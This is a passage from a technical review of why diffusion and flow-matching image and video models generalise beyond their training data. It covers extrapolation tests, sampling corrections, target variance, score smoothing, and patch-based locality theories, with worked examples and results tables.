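These experiments used small networks trained from scratch on simple simulations, but later work has found similar failures. *What about gravity in video generation?* (2025) fine-tuned OpenSora, an open video model, on simulated motion, then tested it on higher drops, faster throws, steeper ramps and different friction. The error in acceleration nearly doubled on these tests, to 6.15. Further training with rewards for obeying Newton's laws improved every measure outside the training range. The rewards encode the law that the model had failed to infer from its examples, so the improvement is weaker evidence of extrapolation from data alone.

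*The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) cites evaluations from 2025 and 2026 in which larger video diffusion models still copied the nearest familiar motion. But it finds that a video's physical plausibility can be read from the models' internal states, even when the videos they generate break physical laws. A model that fails a capped-range test may therefore still have the relevant information, because the test measures only what the model generates.

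Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning How the World Evolves*, used the same simulator with speeds between 1 and 4 in training and between 0.05 and 6 in testing. They compared a diffusion transformer with a model that has the arithmetic of motion built in. Their model turns each of the three opening frames into a short list of coordinates and finds velocity and acceleration by subtraction. A small network predicts only the change in acceleration, and fixed steps do the rest:

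- new acceleration = old acceleration + predicted change
- new velocity = old velocity + new acceleration
- new position = old position + new velocity

If a ball is at positions 0, 6 and 12 in the first three frames, its velocity is 6 per frame and its acceleration is 0. If the network predicts no change in velocity, the next position is 18, even if no training ball moved faster than 4 per frame. The table shows the average position error over five kinds of motion, with a separate model for each.

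| Model | Inside the range | Outside the range |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion transformer | 0.069 | 0.369 |
| Coordinates without the motion arithmetic | 0.104 | 0.273 |
| Coordinates with the motion arithmetic | 0.044 | 0.057 |

The result shows that the opening frames contain enough information to extrapolate, and that a suitable architecture can use it. It doesn't show that a diffusion model can, because the successful model predicts the future in a single pass without noise, rather than by diffusion. The comparison also rests on one training run per model, and the gap between the models depends on the setting. When a single model of each type was trained on all five motions at half the resolution, the errors outside the training range were 0.222 for the diffusion transformer and 0.114 for the new model.

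### When better sampling makes the error worse

A failure outside the training range could come from the learned score or from the sampling procedure. Soiffer and colleagues separate the two with distributions simple enough to have exact scores. They combine two source distributions and a base distribution by multiplying and dividing densities:

p_target(x) is proportional to p₁(x) p₂(x) / p₀(x)

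All the distributions are two-dimensional Gaussians centred on zero. The first source has variance 10 horizontally and 1 vertically, and the second has the reverse. In each direction, the target's variance v follows from

1/v = 1/v₁ + 1/v₂ − 1/v₀

If the base has variance 10, then 1/v = 1/10 + 1 − 1/10 = 1, so the target is a small cloud of variance 1 in the middle of the training data. If the base has variance 1, then 1/v = 1/10 + 1 − 1 = 1/10, so the target has variance 10 in both directions. About 12 per cent of the target's points are more than 3 units from zero both horizontally and vertically, compared with fewer than 0.1 per cent of the points in either source.

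Adding and subtracting the scores gives the right distribution for these two bases. It does not for bases with variance 20 or 1.1, because the scores of the noised distributions no longer combine as the clean ones do. The error that remains even with exact scores is a sampling error. Feynman–Kac correction reduces it by running several samples in parallel, weighting each one, and repeatedly duplicating samples with high weights and discarding those with low weights.

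The table shows the sliced Wasserstein distance between the outputs and the target, where lower is better. The learned scores come from a network trained on 10,000 samples, and the corrected runs use 16 samples in parallel.

| Base variance | Target variance | Learned scores, uncorrected | Learned scores, corrected | Exact scores, uncorrected | Exact scores, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.075 | 0.077 | 0.035 | 0.035 |
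| 20 | 0.95 | 0.096 | 0.075 | 0.066 | 0.035 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.39 | 1.97 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 1.1 | 5.2 | 0.85 | 2.01 | 0.64 | 0.10 |

When the base variance is 20, the target lies inside the training data and the correction helps. When it is 1.1, the target extends beyond the data, and the correction works very well with exact scores but more than doubles the error with learned scores. Running 256 samples in parallel raises that error further, to 2.83.

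The weights explain the difference, because the method computes them from the scores. At almost no noise, the change in a sample's weight depends on

‖s₁‖² + ‖s₂‖² − ‖s₀‖² − ‖s₁ + s₂ − s₀‖²

where s₁, s₂ and s₀ are the scores of the two sources and the base. Take the point (3, 3) with a base variance of 1. The exact scores are (−0.3, −3), (−3, −0.3) and (−3, −3), and the expression is 9.09 + 9.09 − 18 − 0.18 = 0, so the weight rightly stays the same. But only about seven in a million base samples lie that far out in both directions, so the network has had almost no examples from which to learn the base score there. If it returns (−2.5, −2.5) instead, the expression becomes 4.4. The method then duplicates or discards samples because of a mistake in the network. In the middle of the data the scores are accurate, so the weights mostly correct a real sampling error.

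More training data reduces the error slowly. With a base variance of 1 and no correction, the error fell from 0.97 to 0.39 as the training set grew from 100 to 10,000 samples, but was still more than three times the error with exact scores. Training a separate network for each distribution, instead of one network with a label, raised the error at 10,000 samples to 0.76. In another test, on mixtures of Gaussians, generating a few samples side by side reduced the error outside the training data, but generating more increased it again. The correction removed sampling error at first, but errors in the scores eventually outweighed this gain.

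Soiffer and colleagues also generated pictures of rooms. When few training images showed both a couch and a coffee table, the combined scores never produced the two together, and the images were badly warped. These pictures are only illustrations, and the researchers did not measure a success rate.

The researchers conjecture, but do not prove, that no change to sampling alone can efficiently solve the problem in such settings. The conjecture applies only to "vanilla" models, which are conditional models trained in the standard way, with no architecture or training designed for unseen combinations. It does not cover Bradley's windows, the built-in arithmetic of motion or further training with physical rewards, because all three change the network itself.

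### Extrapolation in which quantity?

The target in the Gaussian example is a new combination of horizontal and vertical values that are each within the training range, because each direction already has variance 10 in one of the sources. The target is still an extrapolation in distance from the centre, because its points typically lie further out than those of any training distribution.

The same sample can count as interpolation or extrapolation, depending on which quantity is measured. Suppose a model trains on rectangles whose area is at most 20, including some that measure 2 by 10 and others that measure 10 by 2. A 6-by-6 square is halfway between these two in width and height, so it interpolates in those dimensions. But its area is 36, far above the cap, so it extrapolates in area. This ambiguity arises when several quantities together determine another. Putting a single quantity on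 a different scale doesn't create it, because a speed above the cap is still above it on a logarithmic scale.

Bradley's scenes extend the object count from three to seven. But each grid cell contains a number of objects that also occurs in training, usually 0 or 1, so at the level of cells the scene is a new combination of familiar counts. In Li and colleagues' motion model, the speed of 6 is new, but the network has to predict zero change in acceleration, as it does for every training ball moving at constant speed. Anyone claiming extrapolation should therefore state which quantity exceeded its training range, the limit of that range and the value the output reached.

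A value outside the training range can sometimes be described in familiar terms, but this helps only if the network uses that description. In Kang and colleagues' videos, a fast ball's position in each frame is familiar and only the distance it moves between frames is new, yet the diffusion models failed on these videos. Bradley's coordinate list and fully marked grid give nearly the same information about a scene, but when training scenes had at most three objects, only models given the grid could generate scenes with seven.

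## Noisy training targets and smoothed scores as causes

The results of all these tests depend on how a network differs from the exact solution, so a theory of them has to explain why it differs. One explanation is that the training target is random and equals the score only on average. Another is that networks tend to learn smooth functions, which rounds off the abrupt switches in the exact denoiser. Neither explanation is specific to images, and both can be worked through with two or three points on a line.

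### A target that is right only on average

At each training step, the network receives a noisy point x and the one clean example y that produced it. It never receives the weighted average of all the examples that could have produced x, which is what the exact denoiser returns. In terms of the score, the target at that step is

target = (y − x) / σ²

Vastola calls this the proxy score. Its average over the examples that could have led to x, each weighted by its probability, is the score of the noised training set. A single target can be far from that average, and the covariance measures how far:

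Cov(target) = Cov(y given x) / σ⁴ = I/σ² + ∇² log p(x; σ)

The middle expression is the uncertainty about which example x came from, divided by the fourth power of the noise level. The expression on the right gives the same quantity in terms of the curvature of the log density.

With the training examples −1, 0 and 1 again and a noise level of 0.2, a noisy point at 0.9 almost certainly came from the example at 1, so the target there is nearly always 2.5, with a standard deviation of 0.17. A noisy point at 0.5 is equally likely to have come from 0 or from 1, so its target is equally likely to be −12.5 or 12.5 and is never the correct score, 0. A network that averaged ten targets at this point would typically be off by about 4. It also gets few chances to correct the error, because only about one in 160 noisy copies of the example at 0 lands beyond 0.5.

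The training target is therefore least reliable between examples, where a new output would have to appear. Vastola argues that the resulting errors spread samples into these gaps, and calls this generalisation through variance.

### Scatter between training runs

Vastola imagines fitting many models to the same training set, each with its own random draws of examples and noise, and pooling their outputs. If the learned scores scatter around their average in a roughly Gaussian way, the pooled outputs have the same distribution as those of a single sampler that receives random kicks while following the average learned score. The variation in learned scores between training runs determines V, the covariance of the kicks.

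If the average learned score equals the exact score, every sampling run without kicks ends on a training example. Under this assumption, the models generalise if and only if V is not zero, meaning that the learned score differs from one training run to the next.

The simplest case involves no network. At each sampling step, Vastola picks one training example at random, with probabilities given by the exact denoiser's weights, and adds a multiple of the difference between that example's target and the exact score to the exact score. V is then proportional to the covariance of the target, so the added noise is strongest between examples. For a model that adds up F fixed features and trains on P noisy points, V also depends on the shape of the features and is proportional to F/P. If P grows while F stays the same, V shrinks to zero and the model copies the training data. P counts noisy points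 rather than images, so it grows with every training step. The formula is similar for very wide neural networks whose weights barely change during training.

With a single training example there are no kicks, because every noisy point must have come from that example. The kicks also vanish far from all the examples. If the examples lie on a line or a flat surface, their covariance is zero in every direction off it, so the kicks push samples only along it.

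### Three points and four points

Vastola tested the theory on the examples −1, 0 and 1 by averaging the outputs of 100 models with bell-shaped features. As F/P grew, and as sampling stopped at a higher noise level, the models put more probability between the examples and changed the heights of the peaks at the examples. The outputs differed most from the training set when F/P and the stopping noise level were both at their largest. Vastola notes that this was not obviously the best way to generalise from three points, and the data don't determine what the best way would be.

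A second test used four examples at the corners of a square. In some conditions the models filled the sides, forming the outline of a square, and in others they filled the diagonals, forming a cross. The result depended on whether the features were bell-shaped or wave-like and whether the square stood upright or on one corner. Random targets can therefore let models generate samples in any gap between training examples, but the features determine which gaps they fill.

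Kicks do not fill every gap between examples. In the simplest case, where each step has an independent kick, they can even lower the probability between examples, because they knock runs out of the uncertain region towards one example or the other. Vastola speculates that filling a gap requires kicks that persist from one noise level to the next, as they do when a model's features span several noise levels. The theory predicts that models will tend to copy outliers, because an isolated example has few nearby examples competing with it and so hardly any uncertain region around it. It also suggests why duplicates encourage copying, since the boundary between two examples is strong only when they have comparable weight.

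Filling a gap can also be a mistake. Vastola gives the example of models trained on unlabelled handwritten digits, which tend to produce shapes that are not digits.

### Training with a nearly exact target

If image models generalise because their training targets are random, removing the randomness should make them copy their training images. *On the Closed-Form of Flow Matching* (Bertrand, Gagneux and colleagues, 2025) tested this with flow matching, where the network learns a velocity instead of a denoiser. The point at time t is (1 − t) × noise + t × image, so t = 0 is pure noise and t = 1 is a clean image. Dividing by t gives the image plus noise at level σ = (1 − t)/t.

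They first measured how random the target is. They noised 256 CIFAR-10 training images and compared the exact velocity, computed from all 50,000 images, with the velocity towards the one image that had produced each noisy point. The two directions became nearly identical before t = 0.2, when σ is still 4. From then on a single image dominated the exact solution, so the target was hardly random. With two-dimensional points, the directions did not coincide until much later. In photographs shrunk to various sizes, the switch to agreement was sharper and more complete the more pixels the images had. Both directions contain the same noisy point, which inflates the agreement somewhat, but the measurement still suggests that two-dimensional examples greatly exaggerate how long the target stays random.

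They then changed the target. For each noisy point, they drew a batch of M examples that always included the point's source, and used the batch's average as the target, weighted as in the exact solution. Leaving out the source would bias the target at low noise, because the weight would then fall mostly on the nearest other example. Including it gives the same optimum as ordinary training, with less variance. In the three-point example, a noisy point at 0.5 that came from 0 would ordinarily have a clean target of 0. If the batch also contains one copy of the example at 1, the target becomes 0.5, which is the exact answer.

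Bertrand and colleagues trained U-Nets on CIFAR-10 and on 64×64 CelebA faces, with M set to 128, 256 and 1,000. The CIFAR-10 network had 34 million parameters and trained for 500,000 steps. They computed FID with both Inception and DINOv2 features, against the training images and against 10,000 test images. The less random target improved the results slightly but consistently, and the gains were more stable for larger M. They conclude that random targets are not a main cause of generalisation in flow matching.

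FID is weak evidence for this conclusion because it also improves when a model copies its training data. The researchers point out that their model trained on 1,000 images had a good FID on test images even though it copied its training set. Counting the copies for each value of M would have given more direct evidence.

### Where networks depart from the exact solution

Bertrand and colleagues also measured the difference between the learned and exact velocities for U-Nets trained on 10 to 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. The network trained on 10 images closely matched the exact velocity. As the training set grew, the error rose around t = 0.15 and near t = 1. The rise near t = 1 is expected because the exact velocity changes more and more abruptly there. The generated images stayed close to training images for training sets of up to about 3,000 images and moved away from them for larger sets.

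To find out which error matters for novelty, the researchers built hybrid samplers that followed the exact velocity until time τ and a trained network's velocity after that. They ran each sampler from the same 256 starting points and measured each output's distance to the nearest training image, based on features from an image classifier.

| Flow time t | Noise level σ | What Bertrand and colleagues found |
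|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 5.7 | The learned velocity departs from the exact one |
| 0.2 | 4.0 | A hybrid that switches here is as novel as the network alone |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | A hybrid that switches here no longer generalises |
| 0.4 | 1.5 | A hybrid that switches here gives almost the same image as the exact solution |
| Near 1 | Near 0 | The learned velocity departs again, too late to change the image |

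Novelty therefore arises early in sampling, when the image is still mostly noise. This alone is not evidence against Vastola's explanation, because the target is also still random at that stage. The evidence against random targets as the cause comes from the training experiment.

### Whether both accounts can hold

Vastola's "if and only if" assumes that the learned scores are correct on average, which leaves variation between training runs as the only source of novelty. A real network can also make the same errors in every run, for example because it is too small or too smooth to represent the exact solution. Bertrand and colleagues attribute generalisation to this failure to fit. The two accounts are therefore mathematically compatible and conflict only over which effect matters more in image models.

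With enough data, Kadkhodaie and colleagues' networks, trained on different examples, produced nearly the same new face when they started from the same noise. If scatter were the only source of novelty, they would usually have produced different new images. Vastola explains such agreement by arguing that sampling averages out the noise in the learned score. But averaging it out completely would restore the exact path, which ends on a training example. New images that two models share must therefore come mostly from errors common to both.

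Random variation between models can still reduce copying. Gegenfurtner, Jacobsen and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Memorisation in Generative Models via Riemannian Bayesian Inference*, randomly change the parameters of a trained flow matching or diffusion model, with larger changes in directions where the loss is flat. The changes also follow the curvature of the loss, so that the loss stays low. The resulting models copied less than the original and kept its ability to generalise. Simpler random changes that ignored the curvature also reduced copying but damaged the fit. The experiment shows that variation between models can produce novelty, but it does not show that ordinary training produces enough variation to do so. The researchers explain the result as Bertrand and colleagues would, by saying that the changes break an overly close fit.

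Bertrand and colleagues did not remove all randomness from training. Their networks still trained on random noisy points, and averaging over 1,000 of 50,000 images leaves some randomness in the target. Their result rules out a large effect of target noise on image quality in these models, but target noise could still contribute in low dimensions or in models with very few noisy points per feature.

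### Smoothing the exact score

Scarvelis, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Solomon (2023), in *Closed-Form Diffusion Models*, obtain new outputs with neither a network nor a random target. They shift the noisy point slightly in M random directions, apply the exact denoiser to each shifted point and average the results:

D_s(x; σ) = (1/M) Σₘ D(x + s εₘ; σ)

Here s sets the size of the shifts εₘ. Far from any boundary between examples, all the shifted points have the same nearest example, so averaging changes nothing. Near a boundary, some shifted points fall on the other side, so the average points between the two examples. Scarvelis and colleagues prove that the outputs approach averages of M training examples, with repeats allowed, as the sampling steps get smaller. With examples at −1 and 1 and M = 4, the possible outputs are −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. Groups of examples that lie close together get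 the most weight.

They chose smoothing because networks tend to learn the slowly varying parts of a function first. Chen explains in more detail why a network would smooth the score, using networks with one hidden layer and a penalty on large weights. In one dimension, this penalty acts almost like a penalty on the total change in a function's slope. Noisy copies rarely land in the middle of the gap between two examples, so a network can replace the abrupt switch there with a ramp and barely increase its loss. Chen proves that the ramp is nearly the smoothest function possible for a given loss. For example, at a loss of 0.01 above the minimum, its total change in slope is at most 1.8 times the smallest achievable. Networks trained at a fixed noise level learned almost exactly this shape, and a stronger penalty gave a wider ramp.

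### Two examples and a ramp

The width of the ramp determines whether the gap fills. Put the training examples at −1 and 1. At low noise, the exact denoiser returns −1 for any negative x and 1 for any positive x. Averaging it over a window that extends a distance a on either side of x gives

D(x) = x/a for x between −a and a, and −1 or 1 outside

The sampling equation, dx/dσ = (x − D(x))/σ, then determines where each run ends. The table shows a run that is at x = 0.1 when the noise level σ is 0.1.

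| Window half-width a | Denoiser near the centre | Where the run goes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (exact solution) | −1 or 1 | To 1 |
| 0.5 | 2x | To 0.5 at σ = 0.02, then to 1 |
| 1 | x | Stays at 0.1 |
| 2 | x/2 | Towards 0 |
| 1 − 2σ, so it widens as noise falls | x/(1 − 2σ) | To 0.125 |

When a = 1, the window is as wide as the gap. The denoiser returns its input, so the right-hand side of the sampling equation is zero. Every point that was between the examples when the ramp began to apply therefore stays where it is.

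When a is fixed below 1, the estimate is always further from the centre than the point is. As σ falls, the point's distance from the centre grows in proportion to σ^(1 − 1/a), until the point leaves the ramp and moves towards an example. Only a run exactly at the centre avoids this, so smoothing with a fixed narrow window still leads to copying. However, a run can take very long to leave the ramp. In the earlier example of mode interpolation, where a = 0.9, the run would leave only once the noise level had fallen to about 5 × 10⁻¹³, long after a practical sampler stops. When a is greater than 1, all runs on the ramp drift to the centre, and the model produces the average of its two examples.

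In the last row, the window widens to the full gap as the noise vanishes, which is the case Chen analyses. The estimate stays constant along the path, as in Zeno and colleagues' networks, so each run ends at a particular point in the gap. If the sampler follows the exact score down to a low noise level and then switches to a ramp of half-width 1 − κσ, a run ends between the examples when noise has moved it more than κσ towards the other example. This happens to 16 per cent of runs for κ = 1 and 2.3 per cent for κ = 2.

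Most of these runs end close to an example if the switch comes late. With κ = 1, about 0.14 per cent of runs end between −0.78 and 0.78 when the switch is at σ = 0.1, compared with about 11 per cent when it is at σ = 0.5. Smoothing the score fills the middle of a gap only if it starts while the noise is comparable in size to the gap. This fits with Bertrand and colleagues' finding that novelty arises early.

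### Along the data manifold

Smoothing could also spread samples away from the data, as blurring a photograph does. Farghly, Potaptchik and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Models and the Manifold Hypothesis*, explain why smoothing the score has a different effect. Because the score is the gradient of the log density, averaging it over a window that is the same everywhere gives the gradient of the averaged log density:

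average of ∇ log p = ∇ (average of log p)

A model with a smoothed score therefore samples from a distribution whose log density has been averaged. Averaging the density itself would give some probability to every place within reach of the data. Averaging the logarithm keeps the result very low wherever the average includes even one point far from the data, because the density there is almost zero and its logarithm is a very large negative number.

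Suppose that the training examples lie along a horizontal line in a plane, that the noise level is 0.1, and that the averaging window is a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.3. For a point at height h above the line, the log density contains the term −h²/(2σ²). This term is the same for every example, and no other term depends on h. Averaging it over random vertical shifts gives

−(h² + 0.3²) / (2σ²)

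The extra 0.3² is a constant, so it disappears when we rescale the probabilities to add up to one. The vertical spread is still 0.1, and it shrinks to zero with the noise. If we averaged the density instead, the vertical spread would be √(0.1² + 0.3²), or about 0.32, and it would fall only to 0.3 as the noise went to zero.

The vertical part of the score is −h/σ², which is linear in h, so averaging it over symmetric shifts leaves it unchanged. Averaging does change the horizontal part, which switches abruptly between neighbouring examples. Farghly and colleagues prove that for data on any flat surface, smoothing the log density in all directions is equivalent to smoothing it only along the surface.

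For curved surfaces the equivalence is only approximate, and it depends on how sharply the surface bends, as measured by its reach. The reach is the greatest distance from the surface within which every point has a single nearest point on it. For a sphere, this is the radius. When Farghly and colleagues widened the window from 0.02 to 0.12 in an experiment, the outputs changed from near-copies of training examples to points that covered more of the manifold, including places without training examples.

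Chen points out that stopping the sampler early does not have the same effect. With the exact score, it spreads samples around each training example in all directions, which amounts to adding noise to the training data. Chen also ran samplers almost to zero noise on four training points on a line in a plane. With the exact score, the samples collapsed onto the four points. With a smoothed score or a trained network, they collapsed onto the line but stayed spread out along it. When the training points lay on a circle, networks without a weight penalty produced samples on nearly straight lines between neighbours, forming a polygon. Networks trained on points from a curved two-dimensional surface in 20 dimensions also filled in the surface.

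The training set does not determine which surface is right. Farghly and colleagues smoothed the score of a single training set with windows of different shapes, and the outputs fell on different curves through the same points. For example, a window stretched along a circle made the model interpolate around the circle. They call the model's preference for some curves over others its geometric bias. It plays the same role as the features that determined whether the result was a square or a cross in Vastola's experiment.

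### Smoothing real images

Scarvelis and colleagues applied their untrained sampler to photographs of butterflies at 128 by 128 pixels. Its kernel inception distance, a metric similar to FID for which lower is better, was 0.011, against 0.022 for a diffusion model trained for over five hours. Its images had softer details, as averages of photographs would. The butterflies suit this method unusually well because they are aligned, so the average of two looks something like a butterfly. Scarvelis and colleagues do not expect the method to work for most photographs, because their averages look nothing like photographs.

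For faces, the researchers had to work in a different space, so they trained an autoencoder to give images short codes that lie near a low-dimensional surface. Averaging nearby codes and decoding the result gave varied, plausible faces, some with hats or glasses. The researchers discarded outputs identical to their nearest training code. The kernel inception distance was 0.092, against 0.108 for a VAE with the same architecture, though the quality was below that of the best diffusion models.

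Averaging in pixel space can therefore explain how generated points fill the gaps between training points on a line, but not how a network trained on unaligned photographs produces a sharp new photograph. That network must depart from the exact solution in a more specific way than averaging whole images. A smoothing theory could still apply if the network averaged its internal features rather than pixels, but neither Chen nor Farghly and colleagues test that on photographs.

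### Fitting some regions and not others

Both the ramp and the hybrid samplers suggest that a network can fit the exact solution closely in some places but not in others. Chen's ramp matches the exact denoiser near each training example and differs from it only between examples. In Bertrand and colleagues' experiment, the network produced new images when it was used from the start of sampling, but it reproduced a training image when the exact solution had first brought the sample close to that image.

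*Selective Underfitting in Diffusion Models* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2025) argues that, in general, better diffusion models approximate the exact score more accurately in certain regions of the input space and underfit it in others, rather than underfitting it everywhere. The paper characterises these regions, tests the account with interventions, and concludes that selective underfitting is essential for explaining both generalisation and output quality.

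Selective underfitting explains how a model can fit the exact score more closely and still produce new images. If a model could generalise only by fitting the exact score badly everywhere, any improvement in the fit would bring it closer to copying its training data. A model that improves its fit only in some regions can produce better images while still departing from the exact score in the regions that give rise to new ones.

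At low noise, almost all noisy training points lie in separate thin shells around the examples, so training gives the network little guidance about the space between them. A sampling run that departs early from the exact path may spend the rest of its time in that space. An error measured only on noisy training images, like the one Bertrand and colleagues report, can therefore be small even if the network differs greatly from the exact solution along its own sampling paths. They acknowledge that they did not characterise the learned velocity away from the exact paths. A tester should compute the difference from the exact denoiser both on noisy training images and on points from the network's own sampling paths, at the same noise levels.

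## Network architecture and image statistics as causes

Averaging whole images cannot produce a sharp new photograph, so a network that generates one must depart from the exact solution in some other way. One candidate is locality, meaning that the estimate for each pixel depends mainly on nearby pixels of the noisy image. Bradley used locality to explain how a model could generate images with more objects than any training image contained, and it can also explain new images from models that take no labels. Researchers disagree about whether locality comes from the network, because convolutional layers combine neighbouring pixels, or from the images, because neighbouring pixels tend to be alike.

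### The best denoiser that uses only patches

Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, asked what the best denoiser would be if it had two properties of a convolutional network, locality and translation equivariance. Locality means that each output pixel depends only on nearby input pixels, and translation equivariance means that shifting the noisy image shifts the output by the same amount. Convolutional layers have both properties because they slide the same small filters across the whole image.

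The derivation follows that of the exact denoiser. The squared error of an image is the sum of the squared errors of its pixels, so we can optimise each pixel separately. Let x[q] be the patch of the noisy image around pixel q. If the estimate for q may depend only on x[q], the noise on all the other pixels drops out of the calculation, and the best estimate is

D_q(x) = Σᵢ wᵢ yᵢ,q, where wᵢ is proportional to exp(−‖x[q] − yᵢ[q]‖² / 2σ²)

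Here yᵢ,q is the value of training image i at pixel q. The formula is the same as the exact denoiser's, except that the distance is measured only over the patch, so each pixel has its own set of weights. The weights for two distant pixels can therefore concentrate on different training images.

Equivariance adds a second change. One rule now has to serve every position, so the average runs over patches from all positions:

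D_q(x) = Σ_p w_p c_p, where w_p is proportional to exp(−‖x[q] − p‖² / 2σ²)

The sum covers every patch p in the training set, and c_p is the value at the patch's centre. The 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 contain 51.2 million patches.

| Limit on the denoiser | What it compares with the training set | What sampling produces |
|---|---|---|
| None | The whole image | Training images |
| Equivariance only | The whole image, in every shifted position | Shifted training images |
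| Locality only | Each patch, with patches from the same place | Mosaics of training patches in their original places |
| Both | Each patch, with patches from anywhere | Mosaics of training patches in any place |

Kamb and Ganguli illustrate this with a training set of two images, one all black and one all white. If we code black as −1 and white as 1, the exact denoiser gives every pixel the value tanh(S/σ²), where S is the sum of all pixel values in the noisy image. Every pixel has the same S, so the whole image turns black or white. If the denoiser uses only the three-by-three patch around each pixel, the sum covers just those nine values, so one part of the image can turn black while another turns white.

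At the end of sampling, every pixel has the majority colour of its own patch. Vertical stripes must therefore be at least two pixels wide, because each pixel in a one-pixel stripe has six neighbours of the other colour. If the image is 32 pixels wide and its opposite edges join, vertical stripes alone give 4,870,846 permitted images from a training set of two.

Kamb and Ganguli prove a general version for runs that settle on a final image. Each output pixel equals the centre of the training patch closest to the output patch around that pixel. They call the result a locally consistent patch mosaic. Neighbouring patches overlap and have to fit together, which is why the output can look like a picture instead of a collage.

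### Predicting individual images

The formula needs no training, so Kamb and Ganguli could run it from the same starting noise as a trained network and compare the two images. They did this with two convolutional networks without attention layers, a U-Net and a plainer ResNet. They scored each match with r², the share of the variation in the network's pixel values that the formula's prediction explains. An r² of 1 is a perfect match, and a negative value means a uniform image of the average colour would have been a better prediction. The table shows the median over images.

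| Training images | ResNet | U-Net |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| FashionMNIST clothing | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| CelebA faces, 32 by 32 pixels | 0.96 | 0.90 |

Kamb and Ganguli chose the patch size separately for each noise level to match the trained network, since the theory does not supply it. The size shrank from large patches at high noise to fewer than about five pixels across near the end of sampling. The prediction therefore depends partly on the network it is meant to predict. But a handful of patch sizes cannot encode thousands of pixel values for each new image, so the high scores are still strong evidence that these networks work roughly as the formula describes.

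The small patches used late in generation also explain the familiar problem of extra limbs. Trained networks generated trousers with three legs and tops with three arms, and the formula produced the same extra limbs from the same noise. Once the patches are only a few pixels wide, the estimate in one part of the picture cannot depend on how many legs are forming elsewhere. Aithal and colleagues attributed extra fingers to interpolation between separate kinds of hand, but this explanation does not require interpolation.

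The U-Net's score for faces comes from the locality-only version, which matched the U-Net better than the version with both limits. The U-Net can use information from the whole image, including its borders, to determine each pixel's position. Position is informative in CelebA because eyes and mouths always appear in about the same places. The ResNet's estimate depends on at most 17 by 17 pixels, and its faces were less orderly. A ResNet still gets some information about position near the border, where it pads the image with zeros, and Kamb and Ganguli included this effect in their formula. When they removed the border by joining opposite edges, both the formula and a ResNet trained on digits produced images more like textures than digits.

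Attention layers, which let any part of an image influence any other, weaken the match between the theory and the network. For a public U-Net with attention trained on CIFAR-10, the theory's median r² over 100 images was 0.77, against 0.48 for the exact denoiser. Some of the network's images were incoherent and closely resembled the mosaic, and others were coherent but did not resemble it much. In the largest group, the network seemed to turn part of the mosaic into a recognisable object, often by smoothing the background around it. The theory does not explain this step.

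Niedoba, Zwartsenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Mechanistic Explanation of Diffusion Model Generalization*, independently reached a similar explanation. They found that networks of several architectures share a local bias, and proposed that networks generalise through local denoising because it comes close to minimising the training loss over much of the training distribution. Their denoiser also averages over training patches, but it keeps each patch in its original position. They took the patch shapes from the measured sensitivity of a trained U-Net instead of using squares. The denoiser's outputs resembled those of the networks and had a lower squared error than earlier proposals. Kamb and Ganguli suggest that it matched the networks less closely than theirs did because it was tested on networks with a weaker local bias.

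The same argument applies to discrete diffusion, which corrupts tokens by replacing them at random instead of adding Gaussian noise. *A Boltzmann Kernel for Discrete Diffusion* (2026) shows that locality makes the model match patches instead of copying whole samples. For black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels, using three-by-three patches reduces the possibilities to compare from 2⁷⁸⁴ to 512. According to the paper, this explanation is weaker for small datasets, wide patches or large token sets, because few training patches then match any given input and the model returns to copying.

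### Locality without convolution

Transformers have no built-in preference for nearby pixels, yet they also produce new images. In *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics*, Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues (2025) argue that locality comes from correlations between pixels and that any capable network will learn it.

They start from the best linear denoiser, known as the Wiener filter. It is the predictor based only on the mean and covariance that Wang and colleagues compared with trained networks. It splits the noisy image into the principal components of the data, which are the directions in which training images vary independently. It then multiplies each component by

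λ² / (λ² + σ²)

where λ² is the variance of the data along that component. Components that are strong compared with the noise pass through almost unchanged, and weak ones disappear. In photographs the strong components are mostly broad, smooth variations.

A two-pixel example shows how this produces locality. Suppose each pixel has variance 1 and their correlation is 0.9, as it might be for neighbours in a photograph. The filter estimates the first pixel as a weighted sum of both noisy values.

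| Correlation | Noise level σ | Weight on the pixel itself | Weight on the other pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.04 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.99 | 0 |

The filter uses the other pixel only if the two are correlated, and relies on it less as the noise falls. In photographs, correlation fades with distance, so the filter depends on a patch that shrinks during sampling, even though the calculation involves no convolution. Kamb and Ganguli measured the same shrinking in their networks.

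To compare the filter with real networks, Lukoianov and colleagues measured sensitivity fields, which show how much one output pixel changes when each input pixel changes. On CIFAR-10, a U-Net and a diffusion transformer had similar fields, and both resembled the filter's. On CelebA-HQ, a dataset of centred faces, the fields were no longer compact patches. Their shape varied with the output pixel, and the estimate for a pixel near one eye also depended on the area around the other eye.

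In a further experiment, Lukoianov and colleagues kept the architecture and changed the data. They added a faint letter W to every CIFAR-10 image, always in the same place but in a random colour for each image. This leaves the average image unchanged but makes all the pixels on the W vary together, however far apart they are. When they trained a U-Net from scratch on these images, its sensitivity field took the shape of the W at noise levels where the added colour was still detectable. If convolution forced the U-Net to be local, the field would have stayed a compact patch.

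The result shows that a U-Net can learn to use distant pixels when the data make them useful, but this depends on an architecture that can combine information from the whole image. Kamb and Ganguli's ResNet could not have linked the ends of a W wider than its 17-pixel window.

Lukoianov and colleagues also built a denoiser by replacing the square patches with masks taken from the Wiener filter, which removes the need to measure patch sizes in a trained network. They compared several denoisers against a U-Net without attention, using the same 128 starting points for each. The table shows the average r².

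| Prediction | CIFAR-10 | CelebA-HQ | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact denoiser | −0.55 | 0.40 | 0.19 |
| Kamb and Ganguli's patches | 0.30 | 0.83 | 0.40 |
| Wiener filter | 0.41 | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| Masks from the Wiener filter | 0.59 | 0.90 | 0.49 |
| Second U-Net, different starting weights | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

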